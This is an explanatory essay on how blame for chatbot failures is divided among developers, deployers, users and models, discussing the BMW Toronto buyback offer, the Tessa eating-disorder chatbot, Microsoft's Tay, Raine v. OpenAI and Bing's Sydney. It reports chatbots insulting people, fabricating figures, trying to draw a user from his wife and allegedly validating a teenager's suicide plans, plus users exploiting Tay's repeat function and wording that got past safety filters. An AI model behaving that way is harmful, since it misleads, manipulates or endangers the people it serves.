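# How blame for chatbot failures is assigned to developers, deployers, users or the model

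## Who can be blamed when a chatbot fails

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that has learned to continue text from an enormous number of examples. Businesses, charities and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions, give advice and make sales. Some of the replies are false, and some do harm. Blame can go to the company that built the model, the organisation that offered the chatbot to the public, the user, or the model itself.

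Blame could have fallen on the developer, deployer, user or model in a 2026 dispute over a used car in Toronto. Edelstein (2026) describes the dispute in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, drawing on a CBC News report. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, which had sold it to him. "Quinn" texted him from the dealership, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. Giacomelli asked for slightly more. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. After CBC News contacted the dealership, it restored the original offer.

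The salesperson blamed the chatbot, and according to a CBC headline, BMW blamed a "rogue chatbot". The sales manager later added that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the customer's debt for the dealership's price. For Todd Phillips, a trade editor writing in Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the immediate problem was that the system could apparently make a firm offer without an adequate human check, which puts the fault with the dealership. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* also advised buyers and sellers to be even more careful than dealers, since they can less easily absorb the loss. Edelstein does not name the firm that built the underlying model, but someone could fairly ask why the model confused a debt with a bid. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative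 behaviour by chatbots, similarly spread blame across companies, developers, the model and the user.

The *developer* is the organisation that trains the underlying model. The *deployer*, which may also be the developer, is the organisation that puts a chatbot into service for the public or its customers, as BMW Toronto did. The *user* is the person who talks to the chatbot or gives it tasks. The *model* is the trained system that produces the text, as distinct from the product around it. A *persona* is the character a chatbot presents in conversation, such as Quinn, or Sydney, who appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. A complaint about "Quinn" could therefore stem from a problem with the model, the dealership's set-up or what somebody typed.

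### What goes into a reply

To train a language model, a developer chooses the training data and an objective, which is a quantity to increase or decrease. The usual objective is to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until these estimates fit the data well.

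After this process, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it. In one common method, people judge sample answers, and their judgments become a reward signal for further training. Another company may then fine-tune the model again for its own field, such as medicine. The developer also helps decide whose instructions the model follows when several conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for this purpose.

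The deployer's part usually begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user writes anything. A car dealer's system prompt might set the persona's name, its tone and whether it may quote prices. The deployer can also connect documents, such as a price list or a refund policy, and software then adds passages from them to the model's input. If the policy is out of date, the model can give a wrong answer even when it repeats the policy accurately.

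The chat interface also affects who can be blamed. It determines what the user sees, whether they are told that no human is typing, how much of the conversation is kept, and whether an employee must approve certain replies. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of a user who writes about a school shooting, then asks for a map of a particular high school and for local gun shops. Hilbert argues that if the interface's designer has cut the memory between turns and added no safeguards, responsibility shifts from the model's developer towards that designer.

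The model computes its probabilities from one long sequence of tokens containing the system prompt, the fetched passages, the earlier conversation and, last, the user's message. Because these inputs can come from different parties, a bad reply is rarely the work of one party alone. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The developer influences how likely each side is to come up but doesn't choose any particular roll, and everyone who adds input later can change those odds.

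Chatbots change after release. Developers update weights, safety layers and system prompts, while deployers alter documents and prompts, according to Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models. The system that a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain, so nobody in the chain has all the information.

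### Who controls what in practice

How these stages fall to different companies depends on the business arrangement, and the same few arrangements keep coming back.

| Stage | One company is developer and deployer | Deployer builds on another firm's model | Deployer takes a finished chatbot from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, training data, training | The company | Developer | Developer, which may be the vendor or its supplier |
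| Fine-tuning | The company | Developer, sometimes also the deployer | Developer or vendor |
| System prompt and persona | The company | Deployer | Vendor, often to the deployer's wishes |
| Connected documents | The company | Deployer | Vendor, with material from the deployer |
| Interface and human checks | The company | Deployer | Vendor builds the interface; deployer decides where it appears and what staff check |

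OpenAI's ChatGPT belongs in the first column. OpenAI writes ChatGPT's system messages itself and has publicly committed never to use them to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The commitment covers OpenAI's own products, but a business that builds on the same model writes its own instructions.

Blame is least clear when a vendor supplies the chatbot, because the deployer may not know what it is deploying. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was promoting a chatbot called Tessa as a prevention resource. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent the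 charity screenshots.

University researchers had built Tessa with NEDA's funding, and their version could only return prewritten responses. The company Cass ran it for NEDA as a free service. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had added a feature in 2022 that let the chatbot generate new answers, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

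The parties disagreed about where one of Tessa's lines came from. In October 2022 Tessa had urged another tester to choose "healthy" snacks. Rauws said the line came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. A dated record of each version of the script could have settled the question quickly. Without one, each party could blame another, and both Cass and NEDA eventually apologised.

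### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Disputes over chatbot failures are confusing partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that a party caused the harm, was morally at fault, is legally liable, or owes the people affected an explanation and a repair. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) draws most of these distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It lists causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, where role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The duty to explain and repair is a form of role-responsibility, but it is treated separately here because so many companies fulfil it, or fail to, before any court gets involved.

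Causing the failure is the easiest to establish and proves the least. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the sales manager's account is right, the employee's miscommunication, the model's misreading and the chatbot's freedom to make offers all pass this test. A model can therefore be a cause in this sense.

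For a party to be morally at fault, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in an earlier preprint of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, also require that it acted voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences and fell short of a duty it owed to others. They hold that AI systems cannot meet such conditions because, as they explain in the later version, a system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. One objection is that people often blame corporations, which have no minds either. Porter, Ryan and colleagues reply that a corporation's moral agency comes down to that of its members, who can choose and understand. This reply depends on the claim that models cannot choose, which is the standard view, though some philosophers dispute it.

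If the model can't be blamed, it may be that nobody is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this a culpability gap, in which everyone who contributed to a harm has a decent excuse because none of them could have predicted or prevented it. Hilbert answers that someone made a deliberate choice at every stage of the pipeline, from setting the objective to supervising the model after release. This answer is a bit hasty, because a person who chose the training data may have helped cause the harm without being able to foresee it.

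Unpredictability is a weak excuse, though, for the most common kind of chatbot failure, which is giving false information. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a model whose probabilities match its training data must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, set by the share of facts that appear only once in that data. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can't predict which customer will get a false answer, but it can know that some customer probably will, and it can decide what the chatbot may promise.

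A person or organisation can be legally liable, meaning obliged to pay for a harm or put it right, without being morally at fault. AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, as Porter and colleagues note in their preprint, so a claimant has to find a human being or an organisation to sue. The risk is that the claimant or the public blames the person closest to the failure, who is usually the user when a chatbot fails. Porter and colleagues describe how, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried liability in the courts, while the company settled privately with the pedestrian's family.

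The duty to explain and repair a failure can extend beyond legal liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish culpability from the ordinary expectation that people explain their actions when asked, and from the duty of public agencies to explain themselves to the public. In the Toronto case, the dealership paid even though its liability was disputed. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* gives the opinion of Ontario's association of used-car dealers that no enforceable contract existed, because Giacomelli's counteroffer was a rejection of the first offer and the salesperson then withdrew it. The association represents dealers, and a lawyer whom CBC News consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, since Quinn had already set a time to "lock it in". The dealership also told CBC News that only human employees would present buyback offers in future,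 and that it would make clear to customers when they were dealing with AI.

A hypothetical case can help separate the roles of developer, deployer, user and model. A town council offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about household waste. A vendor supplies the finished product, which runs on another firm's model. The vendor hires a contractor to load the safety sheets for cleaning products, but he skips the last forty to save time and marks them as done. A resident asks whether she can pour two leftover cleaners into the same bucket. Without the relevant sheet, the model generates a fluent yes. She mixes them, and the fumes put her in hospital.

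The model's answer, the missing sheets and her own pouring all helped cause her injury. The moral fault lies with the contractor, because he knew what he had skipped and could guess why it mattered. If local law makes the seller of a defective product pay whether or not it was careless, the vendor is liable, even though it had every reason to trust the contractor's records. The council tested the chatbot sensibly before launch and has done nothing wrong, but it still has a duty to its residents to explain what happened, warn anyone who asked a similar question, and either fix the chatbot or withdraw it.

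### The legal terms

*Negligence* is the main ground for claims over carelessness in common-law countries such as Britain, the United States and Canada. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in its position would have, and that the breach caused the harm. In a chatbot case, much of the argument will be about breach, for instance whether a reasonable deployer would have tested the system on questions like the one it failed on.

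*Negligent misrepresentation* is a false statement, made without reasonable care, that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It does not require an intent to deceive. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada on this ground because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a fare.

*Product liability* holds a manufacturer or seller responsible for harm that a defective product causes. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the defect and the resulting harm, but not carelessness. Hilbert traces the American cases from a defective wooden car wheel in 1916 through an exploding Coca-Cola bottle to a circular saw in 1983. Design-defect cases often depend on whether a reasonable alternative design or a proper warning would have lowered the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends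 strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, which could matter for a developer whose model is used in somebody else's chatbot.

Under *comparative fault*, a court divides fault in percentages among those who contributed to a harm. If a user loses $10,000 and the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the deployer, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the user, the user recovers $6,000 from the deployer and $3,000 from the developer. Where the contributions cannot be separated, courts may instead apply joint and several liability, which lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any one defendant and leaves the defendants to divide it among themselves.

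Percentages of blame are hard to prove when one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste clean-up, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. That would put the burden of proof on the companies, which hold the records.

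## Users as the cause, from Tay to the misuse defence

A company blamed for its chatbot's failure can answer that the user caused it. Microsoft said this about its chatbot Tay in 2016, and OpenAI argued it in court in 2025 after a teenager's death. The answer is partly true in both cases, because a chatbot's reply depends partly on what people type. But whether the company should have expected people to type such things matters more.

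### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft's Fuse Labs and Bing teams built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot popular in China. Tay had the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games and commented on selfies. Microsoft wanted to entertain young people and study conversation.

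Tay came before today's large language models and worked differently. Like XiaoIce, it could search earlier conversations for ones that resembled the current exchange, then rank the possible answers. It also learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, according to *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019).

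Users soon began asking Tay about race and politics, and some goaded it. Tay posted praise for Hitler, conspiracy theories and abuse of Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of an online harassment campaign. Some of these tweets required no learning, because Tay had a "repeat after me" function. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of how they had used it to make Tay repeat racist statements, and one user had it repeat a white supremacist slogan.

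When a chatbot learns from its users, the source of a bad reply is harder to trace, because one group's messages can affect what it later tells a stranger. Tay made a crude remark about rape to a writer for MIT Technology Review who had only expressed doubt that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry. Trolls may have taught Tay the remark, or it may have come from the original data, but in either case the writer had done very little to provoke it.

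Microsoft took Tay offline after sixteen hours. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally released it again during testing a week later, and Tay tweeted about drugs before Microsoft withdrew it again. The second release was Microsoft's mistake, regardless of what users did that day.

### What Microsoft took responsibility for

Microsoft's first explanation was an emailed statement, which The New York Times reported on 24 March. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes a line from it in which Microsoft blamed only users, describing "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

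The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, signed a longer statement, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He began by apologising for "unintended" tweets that, he said, did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay, though hardly anyone had suggested that Microsoft wanted a racist chatbot. He then promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent". He thus attributed the malice to users and made Microsoft responsible for anticipating it.

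Lee then listed the company's precautions, including filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests. He wrote that the tests were meant specifically to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". Testing for that is different from testing what a hostile crowd could make Tay publish, although Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse.

Lee's explanation was that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". People carried out the attack, but the vulnerability was in Microsoft's product. Lee admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but the admission was narrow because it implied that the preparations were otherwise sound. He did not identify the vulnerability, so readers could not judge how hard it would have been to spot.

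Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but not for choosing Twitter, which he called the "logical place" to reach a large group of users, or for the decision to let strangers dictate Tay's tweets. He also wrote that nobody can fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. That may be true of the engineering, but some of the people Tay insulted had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

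Commentators disagreed about how much Microsoft had admitted. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, called the statement a mea culpa. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, agreed that Microsoft had taken ownership of its mistake but added that it should have known better. She contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who insisted that anyone who held him responsible for them did not understand agency. But Neff and Nagy read Lee as blaming users. Both readings have some support in his text. Lee's statement was still a clear improvement on the email, because he named a fault of Microsoft's own. In 2023, after Bing's troubles, Microsoft again pointed to how people used its chatbot.

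News coverage of Tay blamed users more often than Microsoft. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues analysed 56 stories from Spanish- and English-language news sites, of which 40 per cent blamed Twitter users and 17 per cent blamed Microsoft. A third of the stories presented Tay as the victim, sometimes calling it a "baby robot", while only 12 per cent mentioned harm to women or to the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted.

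Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's account. The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because reporters could see the message boards for themselves. The sample, which runs from April to November 2016, also leaves out the first week of coverage, when some outlets were more critical. Motherboard, for instance, wrote that Microsoft seemed to have completely missed that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language.

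### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse

Miller and two colleagues argue that Microsoft's ignorance was itself a fault. Developers of "learning software", which changes its own program in response to its interactions, know before release that they cannot be confident about how it will behave. The three therefore argue that even if Microsoft could not have foreseen this particular attack, it should have foreseen that Tay would do something unexpected and reduced that risk before the launch. They had made much the same case in 2008, eight years before Tay.

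As it stands, the argument would count against almost any system that learns from the public. Miller and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they would prefer such software to be "boringly predictable". A developer can also know that something will go wrong without knowing what to guard against.

However, more specific evidence suggests that Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 that found people tended to dominate chatbots and be rude to them. Twitter's problem with harassment was well known by 2016. Predicting that some strangers would misuse a public account that repeated whatever they typed required no knowledge of machine learning.

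Microsoft's best counter-evidence was XiaoIce, which Lee said had delighted some 40 million users in China. Neff and Nagy answer that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, and that functionally similar code can behave very differently in another setting. Lee described the American launch as a test in a "radically different cultural environment", which is a good reason not to rely on the Chinese results.

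Miller and colleagues call for human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, and argue that it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. This would have been practical for Microsoft. Tay posted roughly 93,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 97 a minute. If each took ten seconds to check, sixteen or seventeen people at a time could have kept up on average, and Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down.

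Their other suggestion, an experiment with volunteers in a controlled setting, seems weaker. Volunteers may be politer than the people who attacked Tay, and Microsoft's own user studies had not revealed the problem. Paying people to attack the chatbot before its release would have been a better test.

Users had other ideas about who was to blame. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found two broad reactions, with little role for Microsoft's design decisions in either. Some people saw Tay as a victim, corrupted by Twitter, millennials or humanity in general. Others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was out of control.

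Neff and Nagy find neither reaction satisfying and propose "symbiotic agency", in which users and the tool produce the behaviour together. This describes Tay well enough, but it doesn't settle who should apologise or make repairs. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues hold users responsible for their own messages but say that only Microsoft must account for what Tay did. The repeat function makes this division awkward, because the user's message and Tay's tweet contain the same words. Still, typing a slogan and publishing it from Microsoft's account are separate acts, and Microsoft had made the second one possible.

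### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans, and that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

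The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists their case for coordination with others.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". To the extent that anything could be called a cause, the company pointed to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*).

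OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that the company cited its rules on users under 18 and a clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Adam had disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

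According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people around him had not responded to his cries for help.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It offered sympathy to the family and said that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It also said that the family's complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

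According to Carrier Management, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. On this view, OpenAI cannot call the conversations misuse. The family also accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model despite concerns about the model's flattery and safety.

OpenAI's reliance on its terms makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable, because a company that forbids people to ask about self-harm has plainly thought that some of them will. This may not trouble its lawyers. Defendants usually list every defence they might need in their answer to a complaint, because they can lose the ones they leave out, and "and/or" lets them choose later.

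The referrals to help are ambiguous too. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked many times, but they also suggest that ChatGPT had repeatedly detected a conversation about suicide, which raises the question of why the conversation could continue.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear mainly on causation, because OpenAI can argue that he might have died without ChatGPT. They are less useful for showing that his use was unforeseeable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million, many of whom will be in distress at any time. Common-law courts generally hold that a defendant must take its victim as it finds him, so a vulnerable person does not lose a claim just because someone sturdier would have been unharmed. Some later plaintiffs can avoid the causation argument. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, an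 advocacy group, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old and stressed that he had no history of mental health problems.

### Foreseeable use and reasonable design

Product law has long dealt with misuse. A court asks whether the use was reasonably foreseeable and, if it was, whether a reasonable design could have withstood it. A chair-maker, for example, has to expect people to stand on a chair, but not to cross a river on it.

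In *Barker v. Lull* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that a product is defective in design if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines rely on the first test, consumer expectations. The state's current jury instruction for that test, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers products "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way", so proving that a user broke the rules is not enough to defeat a claim.

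Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability*, the claimant must first produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The defendant must then prove misuse. According to CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the defendant escapes liability completely only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm.

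A weaker form of the defence only reduces the damages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, a jury may count misuse towards the user's share of fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury. This explains why OpenAI's answer attributed the harm to misuse "in whole or in part". OpenAI would owe nothing if the jury accepted "in whole", but could still owe most of the damages if it accepted only "in part".

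Other states have similar rules. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2025) instructs jurors that a seller must anticipate how and where people may use its product but need not prevent unusual, unlikely and random accidents.

The question about design requires a balance. In a negligence claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of a precaution that would prevent it. American lawyers often write this as

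B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. A company that skips a precaution is careless if B is smaller than P × L. Juries rarely have numbers to put into the formula, but it shows what the two sides need to argue about. B also includes more than engineering costs. A chatbot that refused every mention of suicide would be useless to a student writing about *Hamlet*, and it might turn away a grieving person who wanted to talk.

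The test is a good way to judge Microsoft's defence of Tay, even though offensive tweets are an unlikely basis for a product liability claim. The abuse was foreseeable, for the reasons already given. Microsoft could have removed the repeat function, or disabled it on Twitter, with almost no loss, so even a modest risk made it unreasonable to leave the function in. Learning from the public is a harder case because it was much of Tay's purpose. Microsoft could have delayed the learning or had staff check what Tay took in, but either would have somewhat limited the experiment.

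Microsoft might also have argued that the attackers' conduct broke the chain of causation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires a defendant who makes this argument to prove, among other things, that the third party's later conduct was a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. This would have been hard to prove because trolling was common on Twitter in 2016.

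In the Raine case, if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, foreseeability seems to favour the family. OpenAI's terms, its referrals to crisis services and the messages that its monitoring allegedly flagged all suggest that the company expected conversations like Adam's. The complete misuse defence therefore looks weak. The partial defence and the denial of causation, which does not depend on misuse, have better prospects.

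The dispute over design is more open. OpenAI introduced parental controls, including safety notifications to parents, in September 2025, the month after the family sued. In February 2026 it said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. These features show that other designs were possible, but not that ChatGPT was defective without them or that a notification would have saved Adam. The transcripts are likely to matter more than either side's summary, since they show how ChatGPT replied as the signs of danger mounted.

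### Hostile testing, ordinary use and vulnerable users

The people who attacked Tay deliberately tried to make it fail, so they deserve moral blame. That does little to excuse the company when the harm falls on somebody else. Zoe Quinn had no part in the attack, and Tay's abuse was no easier to bear because a stranger had prompted it. Someone who spends an hour getting an insult out of a chatbot in private has little to complain about, and the same would have been true of Tay's attackers. Such people can be useful, and many AI companies now hire testers to attack their models before release, a practice called *red-teaming*.

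A company has a much weaker case for blaming users when its chatbot fails in ordinary use. The MIT Technology Review writer only teased Tay a little, which developers should expect users to do with a chatbot built for banter. A developer can learn more about the product from one bad reply to mild teasing than from dozens that trolls have provoked, because many other users could get a similar reply without trying.

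A vulnerable user can look like an attacker. If OpenAI is right that Adam disguised his intentions, he found wording that got past a filter, as hostile testers do. But the filter was there to protect him, and people in distress often hide it. A safeguard against suicide has to work for some users who deny that they are at risk. No design can respond to a danger that leaves no sign in the conversation, but more than 200 flagged messages would be considerable evidence of danger.

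OpenAI has a stronger argument when users tell the chatbot little about their plans and the victim is someone else. A woman has sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that defence depends largely on what the gunman had told ChatGPT.

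## How blame is split between developer and deployer

Microsoft blamed users for Tay's behavior, but it had no one else to blame because it had built the chatbot itself. Many later chatbots have involved at least two companies. For example, Microsoft built the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which began insulting people in February 2023, around a model from OpenAI.

### Bing's first two weeks

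Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February, and OpenAI's Sam Altman came to Microsoft that day to discuss the technology. A limited group of testers could search the web or talk to a chatbot. Within a week they were posting strange transcripts, and The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) includes several of them. When one tester asked where the latest *Avatar* film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the tester's phone had a virus and added, "You have not been a good user".

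Around the same time, the developer Dimitri Brereton went through Microsoft's launch presentation and found that the chatbot had apparently made things up there too. Its summary of a financial report from the clothing company Gap gave an operating margin of 5.9 per cent, which Brereton could not find in the report.

On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It told him that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) reports that it also tried to convince Roose to leave his wife, and that Roose admitted to pushing the system out of its comfort zone. The chatbot also gave another technology reporter, Matt O'Brien, a long list of insults about his looks and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin,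 according to GBH (2023).

Microsoft published an explanation on 15 February. By 18 February it had limited each conversation to five messages and each user to 50 messages a day. But it did not slow the product's expansion for long. On 22 February, Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported that the chatbot was coming to phones.

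### What Microsoft gave as the cause

Microsoft's post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*, gave two causes for Bing's poor replies. Sessions of 15 or more questions could "confuse the model" about what it was answering, which is a weakness in the model itself. The model also tended to reflect the tone of the questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". This is partly the user's doing, and Microsoft wrote that Bing could "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies. The post did not mention OpenAI or Sydney, or say that any of Microsoft's own decisions had been wrong.

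The post was still much gentler on users than Microsoft's first statement about Tay. In it, Microsoft accused nobody of malice, thanked the people who were testing the limits of the service, and noted with apparent enthusiasm that a few sessions had lasted two hours.

Microsoft admitted in the post that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for general discovery and "social entertainment". It presented this as good news about demand, but Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) treated entertainment as one of the causes of the trouble. It is odd that Microsoft was surprised, since its XiaoIce chatbot had been entertaining millions of people in China for years and it had built Tay for much the same purpose.

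Long sessions and provocative users also explain only some of the failures. The *Avatar* quarrel started with an ordinary question about cinema listings. The chatbot invented Gap's operating margin without provocation, in a demonstration Microsoft had chosen.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the chatbot drifts further from reality "the further you try to tease it down a hallucinatory path", which places most of the blame on the user. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote on 21 February that long sessions could confuse "the underlying chat model" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). The word "underlying" shifts the blame slightly towards the part OpenAI had supplied, though Ribas also acknowledged that his own team had to do more to prevent offensive content.

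Microsoft's remedy, however, was to limit the length of conversations, which it could do through the interface it controlled, without OpenAI retraining anything. The company also wrote the system prompt, which Microsoft (2023) calls a "metaprompt" and describes as guiding the system's behaviour.

Microsoft could have limited the length of Bing conversations at launch with little disruption to users. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, quotes Microsoft as saying that 90 per cent of conversations had been shorter than 15 messages, so a limit of 15 would have left about nine in ten unaffected. In the negligence formula, B, the burden of taking the precaution, was therefore small. Whether Microsoft was careless to launch without a limit then depends on what it knew about P, the probability of harm.

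### What Microsoft knew before the launch

Scott told Roose that such conversations "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, had similarly told Axios that a company has to get a product out and test it with people. But Microsoft had already begun such testing in India in late 2020, with a chat feature codenamed Sydney that was based on earlier models, a spokesperson confirmed.

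On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what American testers saw three months later. Semafor found another user on the forum who thought the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the complaints were about.

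Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, tweeted after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thought they should have known from Tay and similar episodes that chatbots can go badly wrong. Forgiving them for missing the posts is a bit generous, because a trial is meant to collect complaints like Gupta's, and Gupta had left this one on Microsoft's own site.

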